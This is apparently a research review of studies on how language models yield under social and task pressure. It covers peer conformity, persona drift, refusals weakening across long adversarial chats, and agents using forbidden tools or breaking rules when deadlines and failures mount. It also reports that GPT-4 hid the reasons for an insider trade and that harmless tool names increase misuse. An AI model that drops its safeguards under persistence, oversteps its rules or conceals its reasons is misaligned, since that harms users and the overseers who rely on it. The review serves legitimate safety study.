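The first result is plausible but hard to interpret because the challenges came from eight fixed templates. A large jump mostly reflects which template followed which, so it may be due to an especially effective message rather than to changing direction.

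The evidence that cumulative drift protects a model is weaker. One method describes each conversation by its total drift, but a conversation that fails in round 2 has had almost no time to accumulate any, so longer conversations would have more total drift even if drift had no effect. Another method avoids this problem by comparing conversations that have reached the same turn, but it doesn't account for how easily the model is persuaded on different questions. A model that has already held its answer through several large shifts is probably answering a question on which it is hard to persuade.

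However, Li and colleagues also report that the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift failed after a median of 4.2 rounds, while low-risk conversations lasted 7.8 rounds or more. A better test would randomly assign abrupt and gradual sequences of messages, with the same arguments in both.

### How many dissenting peers does it take?

Varying the number of dissenting peers in a group gives a cleaner response curve than a long conversation does, because each trial can start fresh.

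In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, the older model Gemini 1.5 Flash read a yes/no question about green energy, an answer it had supposedly given before, and the share of its ten peers who disagreed. How often the model switched its answer followed a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) in the share of peers who disagreed. The share at which it switched half the time depended on the type of question and on which answer it had supposedly given.

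| Type of question | Threshold starting from "yes" | Threshold starting from "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 63% | 93% |
| Intentions | 77% | 84% |
| Beliefs | 69% | 68% |
| Opinions | 80% | 62% |
| Values | 85% | 63% |

For attitudes, six or seven dissenters out of ten were enough to turn a "yes" into a "no", but the reverse took nine or ten. For values and opinions, a "yes" was harder to change than a "no". Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compare the pattern for attitudes to people's tendency to give more weight to negative information. A simpler explanation may be that the model already tended toward one answer to each question, so some flips only returned it to that answer. In a smaller test with GPT-4o-mini, the threshold was about 40% to 50%. These questions have no correct answer, so the study measures how models respond to a majority, not whether they give up true statements.

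*Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested open models on content with a known correct label. The models first judged harmless content to be safe, then judged it again after reading messages from six peers, zero to six of whom called it unsafe. The first dissenter raised the share of judgments that flipped to unsafe by about 12 percentage points, and with six dissenters it reached 96%. Much of the increase came before the dissenters were a majority, so the models were not simply following the majority. Qwen2.5-7B's flip rate rose from 6% to 91%, while Llama-3.1-8B already flipped 44% of the time when all six peers abstained.

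The direction of the pressure mattered a lot here too. When models disagreed with a peer's verdict, they adopted it 75% of the time if it was "unsafe" but only 17% of the time if it was "safe". Testing only one direction could give a very wrong idea of how firm the models are.

Combining models by majority vote can turn a gradual change into a steep one. Suppose a panel of six flags a text when at least four members do, and the members err independently. If each member's false-alarm rate (the share of harmless texts it wrongly flags) rises from 30% to 70%, the panel's rate rises from 7% to 74%. In the experiment, the average false-alarm rate of individual models was 56.5% when peers abstained and 87.5% when six peers unanimously gave the wrong answer. The panel's rate rose from 43% to 100%.

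### More peers, little more effect

Adding more peers stops increasing conformity fairly soon. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The models chose a word to fill the blank in a sentence, first alone and then after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all chosen the word the model favored less. Each model answered every question 100 times under each condition, so the change in the probability of choosing each word can be measured for individual questions.

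When the other participants chose a word that the model sometimes wrote on its own, a single participant raised that word's share of the model's answers by 22 percentage points on average, and ten raised it by 49 points. Going from five participants to ten changed the average by less than 3 points. For some models, including GPT-6 Sol, ten participants had less effect than five.

Plausibility mattered more than the size of the group. With ten participants, the shift was 30 points for a word that the model had not written but that was close in meaning to its first choice, and zero for a word with a very different meaning. The effect of repeating a sentence in a prompt also levels off, and its maximum size depends on the question. A tester who found no failures with ten peers would probably learn little from trying twenty, and more from varying the peers' answer. But choosing between two words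 that both fit is a much smaller concession than denying a fact.

### Conformity without a group

Some of what looks like yielding to a group happens even without a group. In Hu and Qu (2026), *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, six small open models answered questions from seven datasets, read some inserted text and answered again. The table shows how often they gave up a correct answer.

| Inserted text | Correct answers lost |
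|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| The same wrong answer six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

The models lost 69 percentage points more of their correct answers when faced with the expert panel than when asked to double-check. Stating the wrong answer without attributing it to anyone accounted for 56 of those points. Attributing it to numbered people made it less effective. Asserting an option that did not exist had little effect (15.2%), so the models were not simply copying whatever letter they had just read.

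More assertions did not always put more pressure on the models. In a smaller experiment with two of the models, a single wrong answer with no named speaker overturned 91.6% of correct answers, while six identical lines overturned 74.7%. When the lines had named speakers, the rate rose from 51.3% for one to 62.7% for six. Hu and Qu suggest that many identical lines look like a disturbance in the text instead of evidence.

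The flips were also large. When a model switched away from a correct answer, it gave its new answer an average probability of 0.92, although the wrong option it was being pushed toward had started at only 0.06. A steep item-level curve would produce a change this large on a single question after one short insertion. But the experiment didn't include weaker versions of the same message, so the result doesn't establish a jump.

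Models were far more resistant in a similar test. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed twelve open models the unanimous wrong answers of seven other participants, using only questions the models could answer correctly alone. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time on average, and 6.7% when asked to reason first. Each model tended to conform most on the tasks the other models found hardest, which again suggests a mix of easy and hard questions.

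Even a meaningless group label changed how often the model followed a wrong majority. When Soffer and colleagues assigned the model to a blue group, it followed a wrong majority 16.4% of the time if the majority was from its own group and 4.2% of the time if it was from a green group.

Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B appear in both studies. None of the three conformed to Soffer and colleagues' seven peers more than 17% of the time, yet the models that Hu and Qu tested gave up most of their correct answers after six lines of text. Soffer and colleagues listed the peers' answers in a fresh conversation before the model gave its own, while Hu and Qu showed the model its first answer, contradicted it and asked again. The wording of the inserted answers also differed. Neither study varied these features separately, so it isn't clear which of them made the models so much easier to sway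 in Hu and Qu's study.

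## Do refusals and persona hold over long conversations?

A long conversation can weaken a model's refusals and its default character even when nobody disputes a fact. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published after people had turned to ChatGPT in acute crises, acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point a user to a suicide hotline at first, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI gave no figures, so its statement doesn't show how long this takes or whether the safeguards weaken gradually or fail suddenly.

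### The Assistant Axis

Persona drift can begin early. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li, Liu and others in which LLaMA-2-70B, talking to a copy of itself, drifted significantly within eight rounds.

Lu and colleagues found a way to track drift inside a model. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. Each model answered 240 questions as each character, under five differently worded instructions. For each model, they averaged the activations for each character, using only answers in which the model fully played the part, and separately averaged the activations for its ordinary answers. The Assistant Axis is the average for ordinary answers minus the average over all the characters.

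At the middle layer of each model, the direction along which the characters differed most had a cosine similarity to the axis above 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. These models therefore seem to distinguish characters mainly by their resemblance to the Assistant.

Lu and colleagues tracked each conversation by averaging the model's activations over each reply and measuring how far along the axis the result lay. A lower position means the model has moved further from its default character. They had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The average position stayed within the Assistant's usual range for coding and writing help. It fell much lower in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, for all three models tested and all three simulated users.

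### A slide or a jump?

The average curves look like slides, but averaging can hide jumps in single conversations. A better clue comes from what predicts the model's position.

Lu and colleagues found that embeddings of 15,000 user messages explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position in its next reply, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. The model's position therefore seems to depend mostly on what the user has just said. If each message gave the model a push and the pushes added up, messages should predict the movement better than the position. A slow slide may reflect a conversation that is gradually becoming more personal or philosophical, and a sudden change of subject could move the model suddenly. In one conversation, an instruction to play a criminal immediately put Qwen far from the Assistant end, and ordinary how-to questions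 later brought it back.

This doesn't rule out a gradual build-up between the two speakers, since users respond to what the model has said and each can draw the other further away. In another conversation, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama. The model's position fell slowly over many turns, and it gave its most dangerous reply near the end, when it endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

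Lu and colleagues tested the link between position and harm separately. They used a role-play instruction and a question to put the model at 2,750 starting points, then followed each with 440 harmful questions. The correlation between position and the rate of harmful answers was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Harmful answers were very rare near the Assistant end. Further away, the rate depended on the character. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A correlation can't show whether the rate rises steadily with distance or climbs steeply past some point, and the paper doesn't test for a threshold.

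They also tried to prevent drift with a method called activation capping. If s is the activation's position on the axis, v is the direction of the axis (with length 1) and c is the lowest position allowed, then:

new activation = old activation + v × max(c − s, 0)

With c = 5, an activation at 3 moves up to 5, while one at 7 stays at 7. Steering adds the same push to every activation, but capping changes only those below c, where the model has moved too far.

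On prompts that used a role to get harmful answers, capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. The three models' original rates were 65% to 88%, so a 60% cut would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of the answers harmful. Lu and colleagues also replayed the distressed user's messages to a capped model, which identified the signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

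### Persona in real programming sessions

Coding hardly changed the model in Lu and colleagues' tests. But real programming sessions can last for hundreds of turns, and *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that many models change during such sessions.

One study copied a real 1,242-turn session at 12 points, asked the model in each copy questions about itself that were unrelated to the session, and then discarded the copy so that the questions couldn't affect the session. For comparison, it asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully in the usual assistant style). After filler, a model might say that it has no favorite programming language, while after the real session it might say that it loves Python. This is a change of style and is not harmful in itself.

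In 17 of 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after filler. Across 57 sessions, the decline was already present a tenth of the way through and then shrank slightly. In the opening of one session, examined more closely, some models changed almost immediately and others after tens of steps. Replacing a long history with a summary, as programming tools often do to save space, neither reset the style nor made the drift worse.

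The size of the effect is uncertain. The main judge's scores showed an average gap of 0.165 points across the 57 sessions, but when Ding and colleagues compared five judges, the judges' results differed even on whether scores went down or up. The gap also varies widely among newer models. In September 2026, it was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Lu and colleagues. A model may keep its usual character while it writes code and still answer a personal question differently afterwards.

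### Refusals when a user persists

A failed refusal matters more than a change in style. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open models on two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labeled every reply as safe or unsafe.

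Depth here is the number of messages from both speakers, so "depth 11" is the model's sixth reply and "depth 101" is its 51st. The table shows the share of safe replies.

| Model | Request | Reply 1 | Reply 6 | Reply 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
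| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

On average, the share of safe replies fell from 96% to 49% over the first six replies, or about 9 percentage points per reply. Over the next 45 replies it fell to about 30%, or 0.4 points per reply. A test that ended after the first reply would have missed nearly all of the decline.

Unlike the cumulative collapse rates in Tang and colleagues' argument tests, these rates could have risen again, because conversations continued after an unsafe reply. But they don't show what happened within each conversation. A rate of 49% could mean that about half the conversations had become permanently unsafe, or that all of them alternated between safe and unsafe replies. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, found that conversations with nearly the same overall level of a harmful behavior could develop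 very differently from turn to turn.

The simulated user's messages generally became milder as the conversations went on. After about 15 to 20 replies, the classifier labeled around half or more of the user's messages safe for much of the remaining conversation, yet the model's replies kept getting less safe. Salmani and Lewis think the conversation history may be responsible, since earlier requests and concessions stay in the prompt and may make further concessions more likely.

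Other explanations are possible. Salmani and Lewis point out that a message such as a polite follow-up question can look safe on its own and still serve the harmful aim. The user may also have become milder because the model was already complying and no longer needed pushing. A more direct test would be to give a model the same mild message twice, once after a history of refusals and once after a history of concessions.

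The study also used only two requests and one classifier, and its largest model had 26 billion parameters. Salmani and Lewis present it as evidence that such a decline can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is.

### The first broken boundary

Mental-health conversations may contain no request that a model should refuse outright, so Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, looked for subtler failures, such as a model promising that a user will definitely be fine, taking on the role of a therapist, or describing itself as the user's main source of support. They had GPT-5.2 write detailed profiles of 50 imaginary patients and then play them in conversations of up to 20 turns.

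In one version, the patient followed a fixed plan that started with everyday matters and gradually increased the pressure. In the other, the patient adapted to each reply and pressed on any sign of weakness. Each conversation ended when the model first crossed a boundary.

| Model | Fixed: crossed a boundary | Fixed: average turn | Adaptive: crossed a boundary | Adaptive: average turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
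| DeepSeek-Chat | 98% | 9.14 | 88% | 3.64 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86% | 9.77 | 88% | 6.25 |
| Grok-3 | 78% | 8.69 | 88% | 4.02 |
| All three | 87.3% | 9.21 | 88% | 4.64 |

Adaptive pressure hardly changed how many conversations failed within 20 turns, but it roughly halved the time to failure. Each model failed clearly earlier under adaptive pressure. The difference was smallest for Gemini, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.3 turns earlier.

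The average turns to failure include only conversations in which the model crossed a boundary. Grok has the lowest average under fixed pressure, but that average leaves out the 22% of conversations in which it held for all 20 turns. Even if we count those as failing at turn 20, its average rises to 11.2, about the same as Gemini's and later than DeepSeek's 9.4.

The fixed plan partly determined when failures could happen, so turn 9 is not a natural limit of these models. One patient spent the first six turns on small matters such as work and a roommate, which made an early failure unlikely. The adaptive patient could apply pressure sooner. The same turn number therefore reflects different amounts of pressure in the two versions, and neither version's count predicts when a model would fail with a real patient.

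About half of the failures were excessive reassurance, which is much less serious than encouraging self-harm. Cheng and colleagues argue that it can still do harm, because someone with an anxiety disorder may come to depend on repeated reassurance. A single overconfident sentence was enough to end a conversation, so the first failure doesn't show that the model would have continued to behave unsafely.

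### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit. They measured how much a model's probabilities for the next piece of text differed from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which also saw the user's original goal. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. If D(t) is the divergence at turn t, their equation is:

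D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

Here g is the systematic change, which depends on the current divergence. The term η is random variation of limited size, and δ is the effect of any reminder of the original goal.

The equilibrium D* is the divergence at which the expected change is zero. Suppose g always pulls the divergence back toward D*, so that each turn leaves only a fraction λ of the previous distance. If the random variation is never larger than ε and nobody gives a reminder, then:

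distance from D* after t turns ≤ λ^t × starting distance + ε/(1 − λ)

With λ = 0.5, ε = 1 and a starting distance of 8, the divergence must be within 6 of the equilibrium after one turn, within 2.5 after four turns, and eventually within about 2. These bounds assume that something pulls the divergence back and that the random variation is limited, and only measurements can show whether real conversations behave this way.

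Dongre and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-7B on two kinds of task. In one, the model rewrote a passage over eight turns, keeping to three bullet points in a formal tone while the user asked for conflicting changes. In the other, it played a customer with a fixed goal in retail and airline conversations. Divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing. In the customer conversations, two reminders lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%, and a judge's rating of how well the model followed its goal rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5.

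Their evidence that something pulls the divergence back is weaker. They fitted a straight line predicting the change in divergence at each turn from the current divergence, and took a negative slope as a sign of a restoring force. But the slope would also be about −1 if the divergence varied at random around a fixed level, independently of the previous turn, because an unusually high value is usually followed by a lower one. Without reminders, the fitted slopes were between −0.96 and −1.43. With reminders, the slope for Llama-3.1-8B was −2.44, which, taken literally, means that each deviation leads to a larger one in the opposite direction, so the divergence would never settle. Eight turns provide only seven changes to fit, so none of these slopes is very reliable.

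Reminders also lowered the estimated equilibrium for Llama-3.1-8B, from 20.4 to 17.6, but slightly raised it for the 70B model, from 14.8 to 15.7. The data therefore give stronger support to the claim that divergence did not build up in these short tasks than to the full theory.

None of the tests involved harmful requests, and Dongre and colleagues leave safety-critical conversations to future work. In contrast, the models Salmani and Lewis tested were still becoming less safe well beyond eight turns.

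### Stable averages and sudden failures

Even if average drift levels off, individual conversations can fail suddenly. Suppose a model breaks a rule at random in 2% of its replies, and divergence is 50 for those replies and 5 for the rest. The average over many conversations is then 5.9 at every turn, yet 64% of conversations with 50 replies contain at least one failure.

A bounded process can also have more than one equilibrium. A model might return to refusing after a small disturbance but settle into complying after a larger one. Its divergence would stay bounded, but it could still move quickly from one state to the other. Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line, which has only one equilibrium, so their fit couldn't have detected a second.

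The equilibrium may also be unsafe. A model that settles into answering a third of harmful requests is stable, but developers would not want to release it.

### Length without pressure

In all the conversations above, the text grew longer as the user kept making demands. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of length from that of repeated demands by adding neutral text to the instructions of AI agents given harmful or harmless tasks to carry out with simulated tools. In most tests, they added as many as 200,000 tokens.

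As the text grew longer, refusal rates for harmful tasks rose for some models and fell for others. With random tokens after the instructions, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%. Its final rate was 10% according to the paper's summary, but half the original level according to the main text. GPT-5's rate started very high and did not fall. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell slightly, then rose sharply as the text approached the model's maximum input length.

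The models were also losing the ability to do the tasks, so a higher refusal rate did not necessarily mean better judgment. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of its refusals. Grok's score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, with most of the drop between 50,000 and 100,000. An agent that can no longer do its tasks may refuse less without doing more harm, much as a strongly steered model can seem safe because it no longer writes intelligible text.

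Performance also depended on the kind of text added and its position, so the number of tokens alone cannot define a threshold. GPT-4.1-nano did better on harmful tasks when the added text was fiction or an encyclopedia article than when it was random tokens, and it did worst when the text was a list of other tasks. For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok, performance declined more slowly when the added text came before the instructions than when it came after.

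A test of a long conversation should include comparisons with neutral text of the same length and with the same pressure in a shorter conversation. Ding and colleagues made the first comparison and found that their models' style changed more after real programming sessions than after equally long filler, so length alone does not explain that drift.

### Later models

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published two months after the company's first statement, describes a new set of long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail in them. OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable, and said that the new version of GPT-5 held up better as conversations about self-harm grew longer. The announcement doesn't specify whether the 95% refers to replies or to whole conversations. If 5% of replies failed independently, 64%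 of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one failure.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that further training had increased safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so the 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. ChatGPT can now also use short notes about serious risks from earlier chats, because warning signs may be spread over several conversations.

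Independent testing also shows improvement. In August 2026, the AI evaluator Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 model versions and users in a mental-health crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. But the conversations averaged about 20 messages, so they provide little evidence about ones that last hundreds of messages.

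## Do agents break rules once task pressure passes a certain level?

In a chat, pressure comes from what someone writes, and the model can always refuse. An agent also has a task to finish. If its tools fail or its deadline approaches, following the rules can become slow, difficult or impossible while a forbidden shortcut still works. The agent may then break a rule even though nobody asked it to. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, call this kind of pressure "agentic pressure" and stress that it is a property of the agent's situation, not a psychological state.

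*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader under pressure from its manager to perform, made an illegal insider trade and then hid its reasons. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) argues that ordinary safeguards, such as access controls and rules against redirecting the user, can combine with a routine technical failure to leave an agent with no honest response.

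### A safe tool that always fails

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this kind. It has 979 scenarios about biosecurity, chemical security, cybersecurity and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself, gathering resources or evading control). In each scenario, the agent has a task and two simulated tools that are supposed to complete it. The instructions allow one tool, forbid the other and describe the harm the forbidden tool would do.

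Every call to the allowed tool returns an error, with a note that the fault lies in the system behind the tool, not in the agent's request. The agent can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool.

Each run puts the agent under one of six kinds of pressure: lack of time, financial losses, shrinking resources, threats to its own survival, offers of power, or weaker oversight. If the agent doesn't use the forbidden tool, it receives up to 12 increasingly insistent messages, from senders who rise in rank from automated systems to board members. Under time pressure, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour. The agent gets up to 12 turns at each pressure level, and the run ends when it calls the forbidden tool or has been through every level.

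The table shows the share of runs in which each model used the forbidden tool. In the last column, the tool had a harmless-sounding name.

| Model | No pressure messages | Up to 12 messages | Up to 12 messages, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% |
| o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
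| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

The average misuse rate varied little with the kind of pressure, from 42.8% for offers of power to 49.0% for financial losses. It varied more by subject, from 34.1% in biosecurity to 55.5% in cybersecurity. Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the misuse, because the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time when Sehwag and colleagues asked them directly whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool.

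The increase from 18.6% to 46.9% is hard to attribute to the messages alone. The second column is cumulative, so it can only rise as the agent gets more turns, and those turns include more failed calls to the allowed tool. A control run with 12 neutral messages would show how much the extra turns contribute. The first column also includes some pressure, because the allowed tool is already broken before any message arrives.

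### No common breaking level

Sehwag and colleagues also report when each model's misuse occurred, as shares of its total. Multiplying these shares by the total gives the approximate percentage of all runs in which the model had used the forbidden tool by each pressure level. For the starting level, these estimates are within about one percentage point of the measured rates.

| Model | Before any message | After 1 | After 4 | After 8 | After 12 |
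|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 58% | 77% | 78% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4% | 31% | 71% | 77% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 28% | 46% | 52% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 14% | 22% | 36% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 7% | 11% | 12% | 12% |

The models have no common threshold. Qwen 3 8B passes 50% before it receives any message, Gemini 2.5 Pro after one, and Llama 3.1 70B after about seven. Six of the twelve models never reach 50%.

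Each model's failures are also spread across messages. About 11% of GPT-4o's remaining runs fail at the first message, 2% at each of the next two, and 3% to 6% at each message after that. Gemini 2.0 Flash also has no single breaking point, though it fails much faster, with 26% to 29% of its remaining runs failing at each of the first three messages.

GPT-4o's hazard is highest at the first message, which is also the mildest. A mixture of easy and hard scenarios could explain why the hazard falls later, but not why it rises from 4% before any message to 11% at the first. Perhaps an agent that has stopped will try something else after any new message, whatever the message says.

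### What a harmless name changed

Sehwag and colleagues then gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) gives the example of changing "fake data" to "synthetic data" in the tool's name. The tool still did the same thing, and the instructions still identified it and warned of the same consequences.

For o4-mini, the 12 messages raised misuse by 8 percentage points, and the new name raised it by another 43.5. The same calculation from shares and totals suggests that o4-mini misused the renamed tool in about 33% of runs before any message arrived, twice its rate with the original name after all 12 messages. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 also misused the renamed tool without messages more often than the original tool with them.

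Sehwag and colleagues call this shallow alignment, because the models seem to react more to alarming words than to the consequences described in their instructions. The effect was small for models that already misused the tool in most runs, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash. For the more cautious models, a test with obviously sinister tool names would make them look much safer than they are with ordinary software, where dangerous functions often have dull names.

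### When the goal conflicts with a rule

Jiang and Tang created pressure by giving agents goals that conflicted with their rules. In one travel-planning task, the user has to reach Tokyo by 9:00, but the rules forbid flying. The agent searches for trains and finds that the fastest arrives five hours late. In the published example, it decides to book a flight "as an exception". Without the urgent wording, the agent reached the same dead end but refused.

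The researchers adapted three existing sets of agent tasks and added a medical scenario. Their safety score is the average share of applicable rules that an agent followed at each step. Their success score counts tasks in which the agent reached the goal, even by breaking a rule. It also counts well-explained refusals when the task was impossible within the rules.

| Model | Safety, low pressure | Safety, high pressure | Success, low pressure | Success, high pressure |
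|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43% | 32% | 13% | 9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46% | 33% | 12% | 12% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43% | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 47% | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 55% | 61% | 69% |

Safety fell for all five models. Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents trade safety for success, and GPT-4o fits this description. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety fell the most, and it also became less successful, so breaking rules didn't always help agents succeed.

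They also claim that better reasoning makes the problem worse, because stronger models produce more elaborate excuses. The evidence for this is weak. Llama-3-70B scored much higher than Qwen3-8B for making excuses, yet its safety fell by only 3 percentage points, compared with 10 for Qwen3-8B. Asking GPT-4o to review its plan before acting increased its safety loss from 16.6 to 18.0 points, but doing the same with Qwen3-32B slightly reduced the loss.

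As a remedy, Jiang and Tang shielded the agent's planner from urgent messages and tool failures. This reduced Gemini's loss of safety from 22.4 to 12.5 points, but GPT-4o's only from 16.6 to 14.6.

The experiment used only two levels of pressure, so it can't distinguish a gradual decline from a sudden one. Even at low pressure, the agents followed at most 71% of the rules, so none of them was mostly safe to begin with.

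### Some pressures make models more careful

Adding pressure doesn't always make a model more likely to break a rule. *GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) contains 200 workplace dilemmas in advertising, customer support, hiring and finance. In one, a large customer will leave unless the company builds a custom feature that company rules forbid. The model can follow the rule, break it or pass the decision to a superior.

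Each dilemma has a plain version and five versions that each add one pressure: a benefit to the company's goals, a risk in following the rule, an ethical or emotional appeal, encouragement from influential people, or a personal reward. Seven people with work experience also judged each version. They followed the rule in 71.8% of plain cases and in 42% to 52% of pressured cases. They broke it in 10.9% of plain cases, 20.1% of cases with a personal reward and 33.4% of cases with encouragement from influential people.

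Personal rewards had the opposite effect on several models. Gemma 3 and Qwen-3 broke most of the rules in the plain versions, but fewer when they stood to gain personally. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss broke the rule in 0.6% to 4.0% of these cases. Kawarada and colleagues suggest that training discourages self-serving behavior. In one explanation, GPT-4.1 acknowledged the reward but prioritized the risk to the organization.

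Under pressure, GPT-5 mostly referred decisions to a superior. It did so for 31.3% of decisions in the plain versions and 54% to 72% in the others. A fall in compliance therefore doesn't necessarily mean a rise in rule-breaking, and a test that doesn't let the agent ask a person for help could misrepresent how it would behave at work.

Breaking a rule in GAIN isn't necessarily unsafe. The people often disagreed with one another, and their agreement score was just 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The five pressures aren't ordered from weak to strong, so GAIN can show which pressures change a model's decisions but can't locate a threshold.

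### How far apart are the levels?

PropensityBench has ordered pressure levels, but the size of the steps between them is unknown. Suppose a model's misuse rates at four levels are 5%, 10%, 50% and 55%. If the levels are equally spaced, misuse rises sharply between the second and third, but if that step is eight times as large as each of the others, misuse rises in a straight line. We can't tell from the level numbers alone which description is right.

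Some parts of a message have units, such as the time left or the percentage of revenue lost. But each message raises several of them at once, and the levels cover very unequal ranges, with deadlines going from months to minutes.

Counting each message as one unit of pressure hides differences in the messages' effects, as the last six show. Messages 7, 9 and 11 make the situation worse without changing the sender's rank, and GPT-4o's hazard at these messages was 5.3%, 4.4% and 5.2%. Messages 8, 10 and 12 only raise the sender's rank, and the hazard was 3.8%, 3.2% and 3.9%.

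The average level at which a model fails is also hard to interpret without a known step size. Sehwag and colleagues call this average resilience and calculate it only from runs that ended in misuse, leaving out the censored ones. At every level, GPT-4o had by then used the forbidden tool at least as often as Claude Sonnet 4, yet its resilience score is higher, at 5.8 compared with 1.8.

Comparing two models at the same level is still valid, because both received the same messages. But nobody has established a scale for the levels, which we would need to say that a model has a safety margin of three levels or to extrapolate its curve to a thirteenth. Even the order of the levels needs testing, because agents always received the messages from mildest to strongest and kept the whole history, so later levels also came with more failed attempts and a longer conversation. Starting fresh runs at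 different levels would separate the effect of stronger messages from the effects of this history.

### A limit in real units

Pressure from a numerical target can be measured in the target's own units. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, gave agents economic tasks lasting 30 periods and raised the target every 10 periods. In one task, an agent manages investments under a limit on how much it may put into a risky asset. In another, it sets wages. The legal minimum is 2,320 yuan, but the final labor-cost target is 2,200, so the agent can't meet the target legally.

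The tests included three models released in 2026: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5. Scale AI's *PropensityBench* leaderboard, last updated in November 2025, lists only the older models in the first table. No model broke either rule in the first 10 periods, and none broke the wage rule in the first 20. The table shows how often they broke the rules after that.

| Model | Investments, periods 11–20 | Investments, periods 21–30 | Wages, periods 21–30 |
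|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GLM-5 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% | 45% | 0% |
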